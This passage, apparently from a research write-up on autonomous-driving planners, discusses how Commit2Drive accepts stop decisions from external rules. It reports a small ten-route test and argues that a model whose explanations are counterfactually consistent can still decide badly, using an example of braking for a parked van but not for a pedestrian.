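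A binding decision has the practical advantage that other software can supply it. Cercola and colleagues made Alpamayo-1.5 brake by correcting the path itself, whereas Commit2Drive accepts a "stop" from a traffic-light or collision rule without retraining. In a first test on ten routes, adding two such rules lowered the driving score from 53.09 to 51.57. The test was too small to show harm, but it showed no sign of a benefit.

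A planner that reliably follows decisions will follow bad ones too. During driving, Commit2Drive rules out "keep" and "accelerate" when it detects a red light for its lane, but it has no equivalent filter for pedestrians.

Even a counterfactually consistent model can make bad decisions. Suppose a model slows at the crossing only because of the van parked opposite. It writes that it is slowing for the van, predicts that it would keep its speed without the van, and does so when researchers remove the van. The explanation and prediction are both correct, but the car will not slow for a pedestrian when the van isn't there.
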